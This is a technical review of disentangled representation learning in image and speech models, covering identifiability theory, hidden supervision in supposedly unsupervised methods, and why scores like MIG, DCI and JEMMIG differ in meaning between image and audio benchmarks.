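Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for any set of two or more independent factors. Two factors are enough to show the idea. Suppose pictures vary only in an object's colour a and size b, and each follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A decoder g turns the pair (a, b) into a picture. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

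u = (a + b) / √2

v = (a − b) / √2

Both new numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Their joint distribution is still normal, so zero covariance makes them independent, and (u, v) has the same distribution as (a, b). A second model can draw u and v, rotate them back and apply g. It generates the same pictures as the first model, equally often, but changing u alone changes both the colour and the size. No quantity of unlabelled pictures can show which model uses the real factors. The second model's code is the sum-and-difference code from earlier sections, which got 0 on nearly every score.

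The example uses bell curves for simplicity, but the result doesn't depend on them. If both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their pairs fill a square, and rotating the square gives a diamond, which is easy to detect. Stretching each factor into a bell curve before rotating, then squeezing each result back into the range from 0 to 1, avoids this. The new pairs fill the same square evenly, and each new number still depends on both factors.

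In general, Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist, in which every new number depends on every factor and the data look the same. The data alone can't distinguish these mixtures from the original, so a method that uses only the data must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. They conclude that a method needs inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model's bias must make training favor some solutions over others, and the data must have a structure for which those solutions are the right ones. The theorem covers arbitrary data, and they don't take it to mean that the task is impossible on real data, which may have structure that a method can use.

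### Why VAEs often find the right axes anyway

The rotation argument applies to the VAE. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) proves that rotating the code leaves the β-VAE's objective unchanged when the prior is a rotationally symmetric Gaussian, and reports that a larger β doesn't improve disentanglement on the 2D Shapes images. Yet *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) points out that β-VAEs consistently learn codes whose axes line up with the factors.

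*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) traces the alignment to the noise that the encoder adds to its code, which designers usually make independent in each dimension to simplify the computation. Suppose the ideal noise, which balances accurate reconstruction against the VAE's penalty, has a standard deviation of 0.1 for colour and 0.5 for size. If each factor has its own axis, the encoder can use exactly these amounts. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, independent noise can't be small along colour and large along size. The best compromise is a standard deviation of about 0.14 on both axes, which worsens the objective by about 1.4 bits per picture. Training therefore pushes the encoder toward the unrotated code.

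This preference disappears if both factors have the same ideal noise, because then rotating the axes carries no penalty. It also points to the real factors only if they happen to match the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds, which are those along which the data vary most, second most and so on. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) concludes from this line of research that the training data's principal directions determine what a VAE separates. In several families of text-to-image VAEs, it found that the colour directions follow brightness and opposed pairs of colours, as the statistics of natural pictures would predict. Complexity matters too, since *Disentangling Granularity* (Chen, Xiang and Wang, 2025) found that VAEs with an independence penalty tend to separate simple features.

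A VAE may therefore do well on rendered objects because the dataset's factors suit this bias. On recordings, the same bias favours whatever changes the sound most, which may not be the speaker or the words.

### What image models assume

Most image models in this field assume that the factors are statistically independent and that each needs only one dimension. The VAE's prior already encourages independent dimensions, and variants such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on dependence. Both assumptions often fail. For example, hair length and gender are distinct factors, but they are correlated in photographs of faces (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, 2026). *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) notes that most proofs that a model can recover the true factors assume one dimension per factor, whereas its own proofs allow a factor to occupy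 a block of several dimensions.

Simon and colleagues replace the independence assumption with a condition on how each factor changes the image. A small change in one factor shifts the pixels in some direction, and they require the directions for different factors to be at right angles everywhere. They prove that the factors can then be recovered, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured, even if they depend on each other, as long as every combination of values can occur. In their version for independent factors, at most one factor can follow a bell curve, which rules out the colour-and-size example above.

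Locatello and colleagues showed only that the task is impossible without assumptions. The right-angle condition is an assumption, so the result doesn't contradict their claim, although it was presented as a challenge to it. The condition is also easy to break. Turning up a lamp and repainting a wall in a lighter shade brighten many of the same pixels, so the two directions aren't at right angles, even though most people would call lighting and wall color separate factors.

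*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) tells factors apart by which observed variables each one affects. It starts with models that have no decoder and predict the code of one observation from another. Earlier theory shows that, under Gaussian assumptions, these models recover the factors up to an unknown rotation. DSReg picks the rotation with the fewest links between code dimensions and observed variables. For example, if one factor affects 100 pixels and another affects 50 different ones, the correct axes have 150 links. After a 45-degree rotation, each axis affects all 150 pixels, which makes 300 links.

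The method requires each factor to affect a different set of variables, though the sets may overlap. If two factors affect exactly the same set, a rotation between them leaves the count unchanged. This is a risk for speech because a speaker's voice and the words spoken can affect all the same parts of a spectrogram (a chart of a sound's energy at each frequency over time).

### Groups of images

Another way to fix the axes is to give the model pictures that share a property. Suppose two pictures show objects of size 1 whose colours are 0 and 2. In the correct code, the size number is 1 for both. In the rotated code, the pictures become (0.71, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), so both numbers differ. Requiring the codes for the two pictures to have a number in common therefore rules out the rotated code.

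*Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017) builds this requirement into a VAE, the ML-VAE. Training pictures come in groups, such as photographs of one person. The encoder estimates a style part for each picture and a content part for the whole group. It calculates the content part by combining the estimates from all the pictures, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If the estimate from one picture is 1 with a variance of 1, and the estimate from another is 2 with a variance of 1/3, the group's value is 1.75 with a variance of 1/4. The training data specify which pictures belong together but not what they have in common. Bouchacourt and colleagues call this weak supervision, and note that a plain VAE doesn't use it.

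Someone still has to form the groups. *Gated Variational AutoEncoders* (2019) acknowledges that pairing pictures by a shared factor takes domain knowledge, so the training is not unsupervised. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) needs less of this knowledge. It trains on pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors, such as neighbouring video frames, without labels for which ones changed. The paper proves that the true factors can be recovered from such pairs if the number of changed factors is known and the shared factors vary enough from pair to pair.

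Ada-GVAE, the model in "Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises", learns from pairs of pictures that share some factors, without being told how many factors differ. It compares the two pictures' codes one dimension at a time, treats the dimensions that differ little as shared, and averages those. The paper reports training more than 15,000 models on five datasets and finds that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably. The pairs still give the model information, because two pictures chosen at random would differ in nearly every factor.

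### What speech models assume

Speech recordings come already grouped by speaker, because the same person usually speaks throughout a recording. Most speech models that separate voice from words assume that the speaker's traits stay fixed through an utterance while the words change quickly. According to *Multi-Axis Speech Similarity via Factor-Partitioned Embeddings* (2026), the earliest models to use these two time scales were factorised hierarchical variational autoencoders (FHVAEs), which *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data* (Hsu, Zhang and Glass, 2017) introduced.

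An FHVAE cuts each utterance into segments of 200 milliseconds, about the length of a syllable, and gives each segment two codes. The z1 code is meant to capture what changes between segments, such as speech sounds, and the z2 code what lasts through the utterance. The model assumes that each utterance has its own average z2 value, μ2, which Hsu and colleagues call the s-vector, and that the utterance's z2 codes cluster tightly around it. It also assumes that the z1 codes of all utterances follow the same bell curve, centred on 0.

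For an utterance of N segments, training maximises the following for each segment:

objective = R − K1 − K2 + (1/N) log p(μ2) + α log p(i | z2)

R measures how well the decoder reconstructs the segment from z1 and z2. K1 penalises placing z1 far from 0, and K2 penalises placing z2 far from μ2. The fourth term penalises an s-vector far from 0, but spreads the penalty over all the segments. The last term is explained below.

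The penalties are smaller when each kind of information is stored in the code meant for it. *Scalable Factorized Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder Training* (Hsu and Glass, 2018) gives z2 a variance of 0.25 around μ2, and gives z1 and μ2 a variance of 1. Suppose a deep voice shifts one number by 1 in all 15 segments of a three-second utterance. In z1, the shift adds 0.5 to the penalty for each segment. In z2, the s-vector shifts too, so K2 adds nothing and the fourth term adds 0.5/15, or about 0.03, per segment. A speech sound that shifts a number by 1 from the utterance's average in a single segment adds 0.5 in z1 but 2 in z2.

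Under this arrangement, the model can set μ2 to 0 for every utterance, which maximizes the fourth term but leaves nothing to distinguish the role of z2 from that of z1. *Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (2021) describes a similar problem for images, where the model can learn a trivial content code if every training pair shares its content. The last term of the FHVAE's objective prevents μ2 from being 0 for every utterance by rewarding a z2 from which the model can identify utterance i as the segment's source. The weight of this term is α.

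Hsu and colleagues tested the codes on TIMIT by speaker verification, averaging each code over an utterance. With 16 numbers, z2 had an EER of 5.06% at α = 0 and 2.38% at α = 10, so the time-scale penalties account for most of z2's performance even without the last term. The z1 averages had EERs of 22% to 28%, which Hsu and colleagues regard as confirming the separation. But these rates are well below the 50% expected by chance, so z1 still carried a good deal of information about the speaker.

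### What stays constant is not always the speaker

The time-scale assumption applies to anything that lasts through an utterance, not just the speaker. In a second dataset, Aurora-4, background noise also lasts through each utterance, and replacing the z2 codes of a noisy recording with those of a clean one removed the noise. Whether z2 is a speaker code therefore depends on the recordings. Hsu and colleagues chose TIMIT for speaker verification because the speaker is the main thing that stays constant within its utterances. *Unsupervised Adaptation with Interpretable Disentangled Representations for Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2018) relies on the broader reading of the assumption and treats z2 as encoding any nuisance factor that is consistent within an utterance.

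Estève, Mhdaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Streaming Neural Speech Codecs through Time-Invariant Representations*, tested what such a code contains in TiCodec, whose training pushes two segments of the same recording towards the same "time-invariant" code. They trained classifiers with two hidden layers on the frozen code. The classifiers found information about the acoustic scene and the speaker's emotion, but only a moderate amount about which of 1,022 speakers was talking. Keyword recognition was near chance, as the design intends.

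Language identification was also near chance. The time-scale assumption doesn't predict this, because speakers rarely change language halfway through an utterance. A likely reason is that TiCodec's training recordings were all in English, so storing the language would not have helped the model. A time-invariant code therefore holds properties that are constant within each recording but differ between recordings.

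Estève and colleagues also tried drawing the two segments from different recordings of the same speaker, which prevents the code from relying on the recording conditions. They report that this made the code more robust. But this version requires speaker labels, which the original method did not need.

### Other help that models receive

Many speech models are trained with explicit labels. *Disentangling Voice and Content with Self-Supervision for Speaker Recognition* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the voice stays constant while the content changes. Its system roughly estimates the voice, subtracts that estimate from the signal to estimate the content, and then subtracts the content to get a cleaner estimate of the voice. The system is trained to classify speakers using identity labels. "Self-supervision" in the title refers only to the content, for which the system needs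 no transcripts.

A model can also get help from another model. Some systems for recognising speakers take their description of the words from a pretrained speech recogniser, which learned from transcripts. Others take their speaker code from a network trained to distinguish thousands of voices. Chazaridis and colleagues object that the large pretrained models in common use need thousands of hours of recordings. Using such a component also hides supervision, since a paper can truthfully report that it trained its own model without labels even if the component learned from them.

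*Multi-Axis Speech Similarity* describes a voice conversion system that uses an adversarial classifier to remove speaker information from the content code. The classifier learns to recognise the speaker from the code, while gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the classifier's task harder. This method needs speaker labels. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (2026) describes a common recipe that needs no labels, in which the content code is too small to hold everything and a second encoder supplies the rest. This recipe assumes the code is the right size, since a wrong size either lets the voice through or loses some of the words.

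Some factors of speech are known in advance from the physics of the voice. In the source-filter model, the vocal folds produce a buzz that sets the pitch, and the throat and mouth filter it, which creates the formants. In *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a variational autoencoder*, Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2022) trained a plain VAE on about 25 hours of unlabelled speech. They then used a few seconds of artificial speech, from a synthesiser that controls pitch and formants separately, to find the subspace of the code that follows each factor. The subspaces for pitch and the first three formants were orthogonal to one another.

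The labelled speech was used only after training, to choose the axes, because unlabelled data isn't enough to choose them. Sadok and colleagues note that natural images rarely come with as clear a list of factors as speech does. But the speech factors don't directly separate the speaker from the words, because pitch and formants depend on both.

### Unequal comparisons within one domain

Differences in supervision can distort a comparison even when every model trains on the same images. Iliescu and colleagues train their model on 16,000 packs of images, each showing a single shape, and both its domain code and its domain-confusion loss depend on this grouping. They call the model fully unsupervised because nobody labels the shape or the viewing angle.

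The VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE baselines have the same network design and hyperparameters, but their objectives treat each picture separately, so they don't use the packs. The model's lead over them on shape therefore comes from both a better method and extra information about which pictures belong together.

Two other differences favour the model. It has 16 numbers for the domain and 16 for the content, while each baseline has 16 in total. Its domain code is computed from about 12 views of a shape, while each baseline code is computed from one. A single view can hide some of the cubes in a stack, and no method could read the full arrangement from such a view.

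Hsu and colleagues' speech recognition test has the same weakness. They trained recognisers on clean speech only and tested them on clean and distorted speech. The word error rate was 55.5% with ordinary audio features, between 32.5% and 42.8% with the codes of β-VAEs, and 24.4% with the FHVAE's z1. The β-VAEs trained on the same recordings, but their objective, unlike the FHVAE's, doesn't use information about which segments belong to the same utterance. Part of the drop from 32.5% to 24.4% may come from that information.

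Hsu and colleagues' speaker verification test is fairer because the baseline had the advantage of speaker labels. The baseline was an i-vector, then a standard way to represent a speaker, and its equal error rate (EER) was about 10% without labels. When they used labels to find the directions that best separate speakers, its best EER was 5.5%. The s-vector reached 2.38% without them.

The table shows what several models receive beyond the raw pictures or recordings.

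| Model | Domain | Additional information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, FactorVAE | Images | None | Independent factors, one dimension each |
| ML-VAE | Images | Which pictures share a property | The shared property gets its own part |
| Ada-GVAE | Images | Pairs that differ in few factors | Few factors change at once |
| Iliescu and colleagues | Images | Which pictures share a domain | Content is distributed alike in every pack |
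| FHVAE | Speech | Which segments share an utterance | The voice is constant and the words change |
| Chazaridis and colleagues | Speech | The order of moments in a recording | The voice changes slowly |
| Liu, Lee and colleagues | Speech | Speaker names | The voice is constant and the words change |
| Sadok and colleagues | Speech | Labelled synthetic speech, after training | Pitch and formants are separate factors |

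### Declared assumptions and fair baselines

These assumptions are legitimate, because by the impossibility theorem a model without any would succeed only by luck. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state their inductive biases and any supervision, including implicit supervision. Chazaridis and colleagues do this by stating that they assume the speaker's identity varies more slowly than the words. The label "unsupervised" is less informative, because it covers both a VAE trained on isolated pictures and a model that is told which pictures show the same object. Some kinds of help also take far more work to provide than others. For example, utterance boundaries come with the recordings, but someone has to sort photographs by the object they show.

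Stating an assumption justifies using it, but the method shouldn't get credit for what the assumption contributed. A fair baseline would get the same information. For Iliescu and colleagues' experiment, the obvious choice is the ML-VAE, trained on the same packs with the same networks and the same 32 numbers, and given the same number of views at test time. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested their model with both single pictures and several pictures per person. Training Ada-GVAE on pairs from the same packs would show how much the results depend on telling the model which part of the code the pictures share.

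Iliescu and colleagues' version without the domain-confusion loss is a fair baseline for that loss because it still uses the packs, but it can't show what the packs contribute. Retraining the full model on packs of randomly chosen pictures would show that, since only the grouping would change.

Researchers can also use groups with a plain VAE after training it. For the speech recognition test, they could average the β-VAE codes over each utterance and subtract that average from each code, which would remove much of what stays constant, such as the voice and the microphone. If the recogniser then made about as many errors as with z1, the FHVAE's advantage would come from knowing the utterance boundaries, not from its more elaborate model.

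## How data, factors and score scales differ between images and audio

Scores for an image model and an audio model wouldn't be comparable even if both had the same amount of help in training. Their test data have different kinds of labels, and most scores depend on the number of factors and how many values each factor can take.

### Image sets that contain every combination

Researchers made the standard image sets to test disentanglement. dSprites, also known as 2D Shapes, shows a simple shape that varies in five factors. 3D Shapes shows an object in a room, with 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, eight sizes, four object shapes and 15 viewing angles. A graphics program drew every combination once, producing 480,000 pictures. Nothing else varies, so the values of these six factors determine every pixel.

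Such a grid prevents the misleading results that correlated or unlabelled factors cause. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores require sets of pictures that share one factor, such as wall colour, while the others vary, and an evaluator can look these up in the grid.

### The 12,000-model experiment

When labels come with the data, scoring thousands of models takes only computing time. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They trained six kinds of VAE, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds, which makes 1,800 models per dataset. All models had the same network design and ten latent dimensions. The datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB and three versions of dSprites with unlabelled random variation: random colours, a noisy background, or a patch of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as the background.

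On dSprites, its coloured version and its *Scream* version, every score except Modularity ranked the models similarly, but on the other four datasets the same scores agreed only mildly. The closest pairs were the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, and MIG and DCI disentanglement.

The choice among the six methods explained only 37% of the variance in a model's score on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with a poor penalty strength often outscored one with a good penalty strength because it had a luckier seed.

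These averages hide large differences between datasets. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, adds MPI3D, a set of robot-arm pictures, and gives the figures separately. These are the ones for MIG:

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 72% | 89% | 11% |
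| dSprites | 27% | 71% | 29% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| 3D Shapes | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| MPI3D | 45% | 56% | 44% |
| dSprites with a noisy background | 10% | 29% | 71% |

Adding noise to the background of dSprites raised the share of variation in scores due to the random seed from 29% to 71%. Recordings usually contain noise too, so a comparison of audio models based on one training run each is weak evidence.

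Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transfer. They picked the method and regularization strength with the best score for one seed, then compared that choice with a randomly chosen model on another seed. The table shows how often the picked settings did at least as well as the random model, which would be about 50% by chance.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
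| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version. If the best settings for photographs of toys are of little use for rendered cars, they are unlikely to suit speech.

### What speech corpora label

TIMIT contains sentences of American English read by 630 speakers, with labels for the speaker and the phonemes. LibriSpeech contains readings from audiobooks, with labels for the speaker and the text. These labels don't describe everything that affects the sound. Pitch, speed and mood also vary, even when the same person reads the same sentence twice. No corpus of natural speech has every speaker reading every sentence at every pitch in every room.

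Some labels can't vary separately from the speaker's identity. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* tested its model on recordings of 153 people, including patients with the nerve disease ALS, labelled by clinical stage. Each participant has only one stage, so a classifier can predict the stage of anyone whose voice it recognises. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, classifiers predicted the stage with up to 0.94 accuracy. When the test data contained only new people, accuracy fell to between 0.27 and 0.34, no better than always guessing the most common stage.

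### Synthetic tones: SynTone

The simplest way to get complete labels for audio is to generate the audio synthetically. *Learning Disentangled Audio Representations Through Controlled Synthesis* (Brima, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynTone, a dataset of 32,000 one-second tones covering every combination of four timbres (sine, triangle, square and sawtooth waves), 20 levels of loudness and 400 frequencies from 440 to 8,000 Hz.

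They trained four kinds of VAE on spectrograms of the tones:

| Model | MIG | SAP | Modularity | JEMMIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.280 | 0.045 | 0.651 | 0.300 |
| β-VAE | 0.184 | 0.035 | 0.750 | 0.201 |
| FactorVAE | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.762 | 0.126 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.166 | 0.023 | 0.747 | 0.183 |

The plain VAE led on compactness, which surprised Brima and colleagues, and FactorVAE led on modularity. The plain VAE also led on JEMMIG, although Brima and colleagues say FactorVAE did. They treat lower scores as better, which is right for the original form of JEMMIG, but their values are too small for that form. An original JEMMIG score is at least a factor's entropy times 1 minus its MIG, and for FactorVAE that minimum averages more than 2 bits. The values fit only the rescaled version, on which 1 is best.

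The reported spreads come from ten evaluations of each model, not ten training runs, so they don't include the effect of the random seed, which was large for images. Retraining the four methods could change their ranking.

Complete labels also don't guarantee that a model can recover the factors. A square wave is a sine wave plus overtones at odd multiples of its frequency, starting at three times. SynTone's sampling rate can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, so a square wave above 2,667 Hz has no overtones in that range. If the frequencies are evenly spaced, this affects about 70% of them. With the overtones filtered out, a square wave at these frequencies is just a slightly louder sine wave, so it is correct for a code to represent the difference in timbre as a difference in loudness. Without filtering, the overtones reappear as false tones at lower frequencies that depend on the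 original frequency.

### Synthetic speech: SynSpeech

SynSpeech contains spoken sentences instead of tones. In *Learning Disentangled Speech Representations*, Brima, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 500 sentences. A speech synthesiser then read them in voices taken from LibriSpeech and in up to four styles: default, friendly, sad and whispering. The 184,560 recordings come in three versions.

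| Version | Speakers | Sentences | Styles | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 500 | 1 | 25,000 |
| Medium | 25 | 500 | 4 | 50,000 |
| Large | 249 | 110 | 4 | 109,560 |

Each version contains every combination of speaker, sentence and style. Gender is labelled too, but the speaker determines it. A dimension that identifies the speaker perfectly therefore also identifies the gender, which lowers its modularity score when both count as factors.

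Brima and colleagues tested RAVE, a VAE that generates audio waveforms and encodes about three seconds of sound as 16 dimensions, each with 256 values over time. They trained linear probes on each dimension to predict the speaker, gender and style, and computed several scores per dimension. The table shows which dimension scored best for each factor.

| Factor | Linear probe | Explicitness | MIG | IRS |
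|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Gender | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Style | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The probes and the explicitness score give nearly the same results. On explicitness, dimension 3 is a close second for speaker and dimension 0 is a close second for style. Both methods train a simple classifier. MIG and IRS often rank other dimensions highest.

The sizes of the scores differ even more. For the speaker, explicitness over all 16 dimensions was 0.99, on a scale where 0 is guessing, while MIG never exceeded 0.03. These results are compatible because the whole code identifies the speaker almost perfectly, but no single dimension is much more informative about the speaker than the others.

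Brima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the probes assuming a linear relation, which the information-based scores don't, but the time axis may matter more. MIG is the gap in information between the two most informative dimensions of a code, so a separate MIG for each dimension makes sense if the 256 time steps were treated as the code. Neighbouring time steps carry almost the same information about a voice, so the gap between the two most informative steps would be close to zero however well the dimension isolated the speaker.

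JEMMIG causes confusion here as well. The formula in the paper makes 1 the best value, but the tables mark lower as better, which makes the emptiest dimensions look like some of the best. The formula also doesn't give 0 to a dimension that contains nothing about a factor. With B bins, such a dimension gets

(log B − H(z)) / (H(v) + log B)

where H(z) is the entropy of the dimension and H(v) is the entropy of the factor. With ten bins and 2.25 bits for H(z), the result is 0.13 for 25 speakers, 0.20 for four styles and 0.25 for two equally common genders. Dimensions 12 to 15, which contain almost no information about any of the factors, averaged 0.13, 0.20 and 0.25. The higher values for gender, which Brima and colleagues suggest may be a sign of redundant encoding, can therefore result from its having only two values.

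### Acoustic measurements in place of unknown factors

For natural speech, researchers can measure properties of the sound and treat them as factors. *Investigating Speaker Embedding Disentanglement on Natural Read Speech* (Kuhlmann, Meise and colleagues, 2023) does this for speaker embeddings, which are lists of 256 numbers from a network trained to recognise voices. The researchers ranked 62 acoustic statistics per utterance by how well they distinguish 1,100 speakers, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates known groups. They used the top ten as stand-in factors, including average pitch, the average frequencies of the first three formants, and measures of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies.

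They then trained VAEs to compress the embeddings into 128 numbers, hoping that separate dimensions would capture separate properties of the voice. The table shows the three DCI scores and the EER of a verifier that compared the reconstructed embeddings. Explicitness is a prediction error, so lower is better.

| Code | EER | Compactness | Modularity | Explicitness (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, β = 0 | 1.02% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
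| β-VAE, β = 0.001 | 1.04% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.01 | 3.59% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.1 | 31.54% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

A mild penalty made the codes more compact but less modular, and a strong one destroyed most of the information about the speaker. Locatello and colleagues used β values between 1 and 16 for images, and the lowest of these is ten times the value that destroyed the speaker information. The values are hard to compare because β weights the penalty against the reconstruction error, whose size depends on the kind of data and how many numbers describe each example.

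The low modularity doesn't prove that the VAE failed, because the stand-in factors are highly correlated, as Kuhlmann and colleagues point out. In one model, the first dimension held most of the information about pitch and the formants. That dimension could reflect a single real cause, such as the size of the speaker's vocal tract and vocal folds, which DCI counts as a mixture of several factors.

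The explicitness figures are also hard to interpret because they come without a chance-level error for comparison. The probes' error rose only from 0.27 to 0.31, while the equal error rate (EER) rose from about 1% to almost 32%. Either the acoustic properties survived when most of the speaker's identity was lost, or the probes were never much better than guessing.

### Image scores on TIMIT

The 2026 study with the ALS recordings also applied DCI, the Modularity score and the IRS to TIMIT, with phoneme and speaker as the only two factors. Its model, DecVAE, splits speech into frequency bands with a method such as EWT or FD and gives each band its own part of the code. The comparison includes the FHVAE and the PCA-reduced output of wav2vec2, a speech model pretrained on 960 hours of recordings.

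| Model | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecVAE with EWT | 0.256 | 0.376 | 0.875 |
| DecVAE with FD | 0.172 | 0.394 | 0.872 |
| β-VAE | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.669 |
| FHVAE | 0.205 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| wav2vec2 with PCA | 0.464 | 0.660 | 0.602 |

DecVAE's clearest lead is on IRS, but the study found that IRS and Modularity have high chance levels, which some of the models didn't exceed. DecVAE's lead on disentanglement is doubtful because only one of its two versions beat the β-VAE, and its codes had 320 dimensions against 64 for the β-VAE. The study confirmed that a longer code alone can raise DCI disentanglement.

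Shortening a code can change its disentanglement score substantially, in either direction. HuBERT, another pretrained speech model, scored 0.842 on simulated vowels with all 768 dimensions, but 0.399 after PCA reduced them to 192. On TIMIT, reducing HuBERT's code to 320 dimensions raised the score from 0.351 to 0.433. PCA also rotates the code, so the change in score reflects both effects, and a simple correction for length wouldn't make the two datasets comparable.

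The overall ranking depended on which scores the study averaged. In a robustness check on the simulated vowels, DecVAE with FD came first in eight of ten conditions when the average covered four selected scores, but came sixth when it covered every score.

### Why equal numbers do not mean equal separation

Suppose an image model and a speech model both get 0.6 on the β-VAE score. With K equally common factors, rescaling the score so that chance becomes 0 gives

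(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

After correcting for guessing, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2 on a speech set with two factors and (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 on dSprites, which has five. The same raw score therefore puts the image model halfway between guessing and a perfect score, but the speech model only a fifth of the way.

DCI disentanglement has the same problem, even though it already runs from 0 to 1. With K factors, a dimension that splits its importance evenly between two of them scores 1 − log_K 2. This score is 0 on TIMIT, where phoneme and speaker are the only factors, 0.57 on dSprites and 0.61 on 3D Shapes. To reach 0.61 with two factors, a dimension would need about 92% of its importance in one of them. Completeness depends similarly on the length of the code. The duplicated shape that scored 0.70 in a code of ten dimensions would score 0.88 in one of 320.

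These scores are easier to interpret as effective numbers of dimensions or factors. A completeness of C in a code of D dimensions corresponds to a factor spread evenly over D^(1 − C) dimensions. Kuhlmann and colleagues' original embeddings, with 256 dimensions and a compactness of 0.29, have an effective number of about 51 dimensions per factor, and their autoencoder has about 21. A modularity of M with K factors corresponds to K^(1 − M) factors per dimension. This is about four for the autoencoder and six for their β-VAE with β = 0.01.

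Binning can limit MIG to a value below 1, even for a perfect code. A dimension sorted into 20 bins can convey at most log₂20, or 4.3 bits. No factor in 3D Shapes has more than 3.9 bits of entropy, so a perfect code can reach 1. Identifying one of 630 equally common speakers takes 9.3 bits, so the MIG for the speaker can't exceed about 0.46, even if a single dimension identifies every speaker exactly. Grouping the speakers into 20 bins would remove this limit, but the groups would be arbitrary.

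Even pure noise gets a Modularity score above zero, at a level that depends on the labels. In a finite sample, the estimated mutual information between noise and a factor is slightly above zero and roughly proportional to the factor's number of values minus 1. TIMIT has 39 phonemes and 630 speakers, so a noise dimension's estimate for speaker is about 17 times as large as its estimate for phoneme (629/38). The dimension therefore appears to specialise in speakers and scores about 1 − (38/629)² ≈ 0.996. On 3D Shapes, where the factors have similar numbers of values, a noise dimension scores about 0.69. This may be why DecVAE had lower Modularity than simpler models on TIMIT even though its code held more information about the factors.

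The largest possible gap between the scores of two parts of a code depends on the metric. An EER can't usefully exceed 50%, so if the content code is at guessing level, the gap is 50 points minus the speaker code's EER. An accuracy gap can be nearly 100 points if there are many classes. Three results from earlier experiments show the effect of dividing each gap by the distance between guessing and a perfect result.

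| Test | Intended part | Other part | Gap in points | Guessing level | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape in 3D Shapes, Bertoin and Rachelson | 100% accuracy | 26% accuracy | 74 | 25% | 99% |
| Speaker in TIMIT, Chazaridis and colleagues | 3.9% EER | 45.8% EER | 41.9 | 50% | 84% |
| Speaker in the teleportation codec, Grundhuber and Habets | 83.1% accuracy | 26.3% accuracy | 56.8 | 1% | 57% |

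The codec's gap is larger than the TIMIT gap in points but smaller after rescaling. Rescaling corrects for guessing but not for task difficulty, and telling four shapes apart is easier than telling 100 speakers apart. EER and accuracy also respond differently to the same change in a code.

When a score has no simple formula for its chance level, the evaluator can estimate that level by recomputing the score with mismatched labels. The DecVAE study did this by shifting the whole label sequence relative to the frames, which keeps each label's natural duration. Shuffling the labels frame by frame would break up the runs of identical labels in speech and could make the chance level look lower than it is.

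### Time, spectrograms and waveforms

An image usually gives one code, but a recording gives one for every few milliseconds of sound. The evaluator can score each moment separately or average the codes over time first, and the choice changes the result. Suppose a dimension is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on the speaker and one that depends on the current speech sound, and both vary equally. When each moment is scored separately, half of the dimension's variance comes from the speaker, so it looks thoroughly mixed. After averaging over 15 independent speech sounds, the variance from the sounds falls to a fifteenth, so about 94% of the remaining variance comes from the speaker and the dimension looks almost pure.

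Scoring each frame separately also makes an audio dataset look larger than it is. The DecVAE study took a new frame every 20 milliseconds, so a seven-second utterance gives about 350 frames, but they all come from one speaker and many are nearly identical. An audio test with 10,000 frames may therefore provide much less independent evidence than an image test with 10,000 pictures. For one comparison on emotional speech, the study kept only 20 frames per training utterance, about a tenth of the data. Some models also use information from neighbouring frames, as the study notes about the FHVAE, which gives them an advantage over models that see only the current frame.

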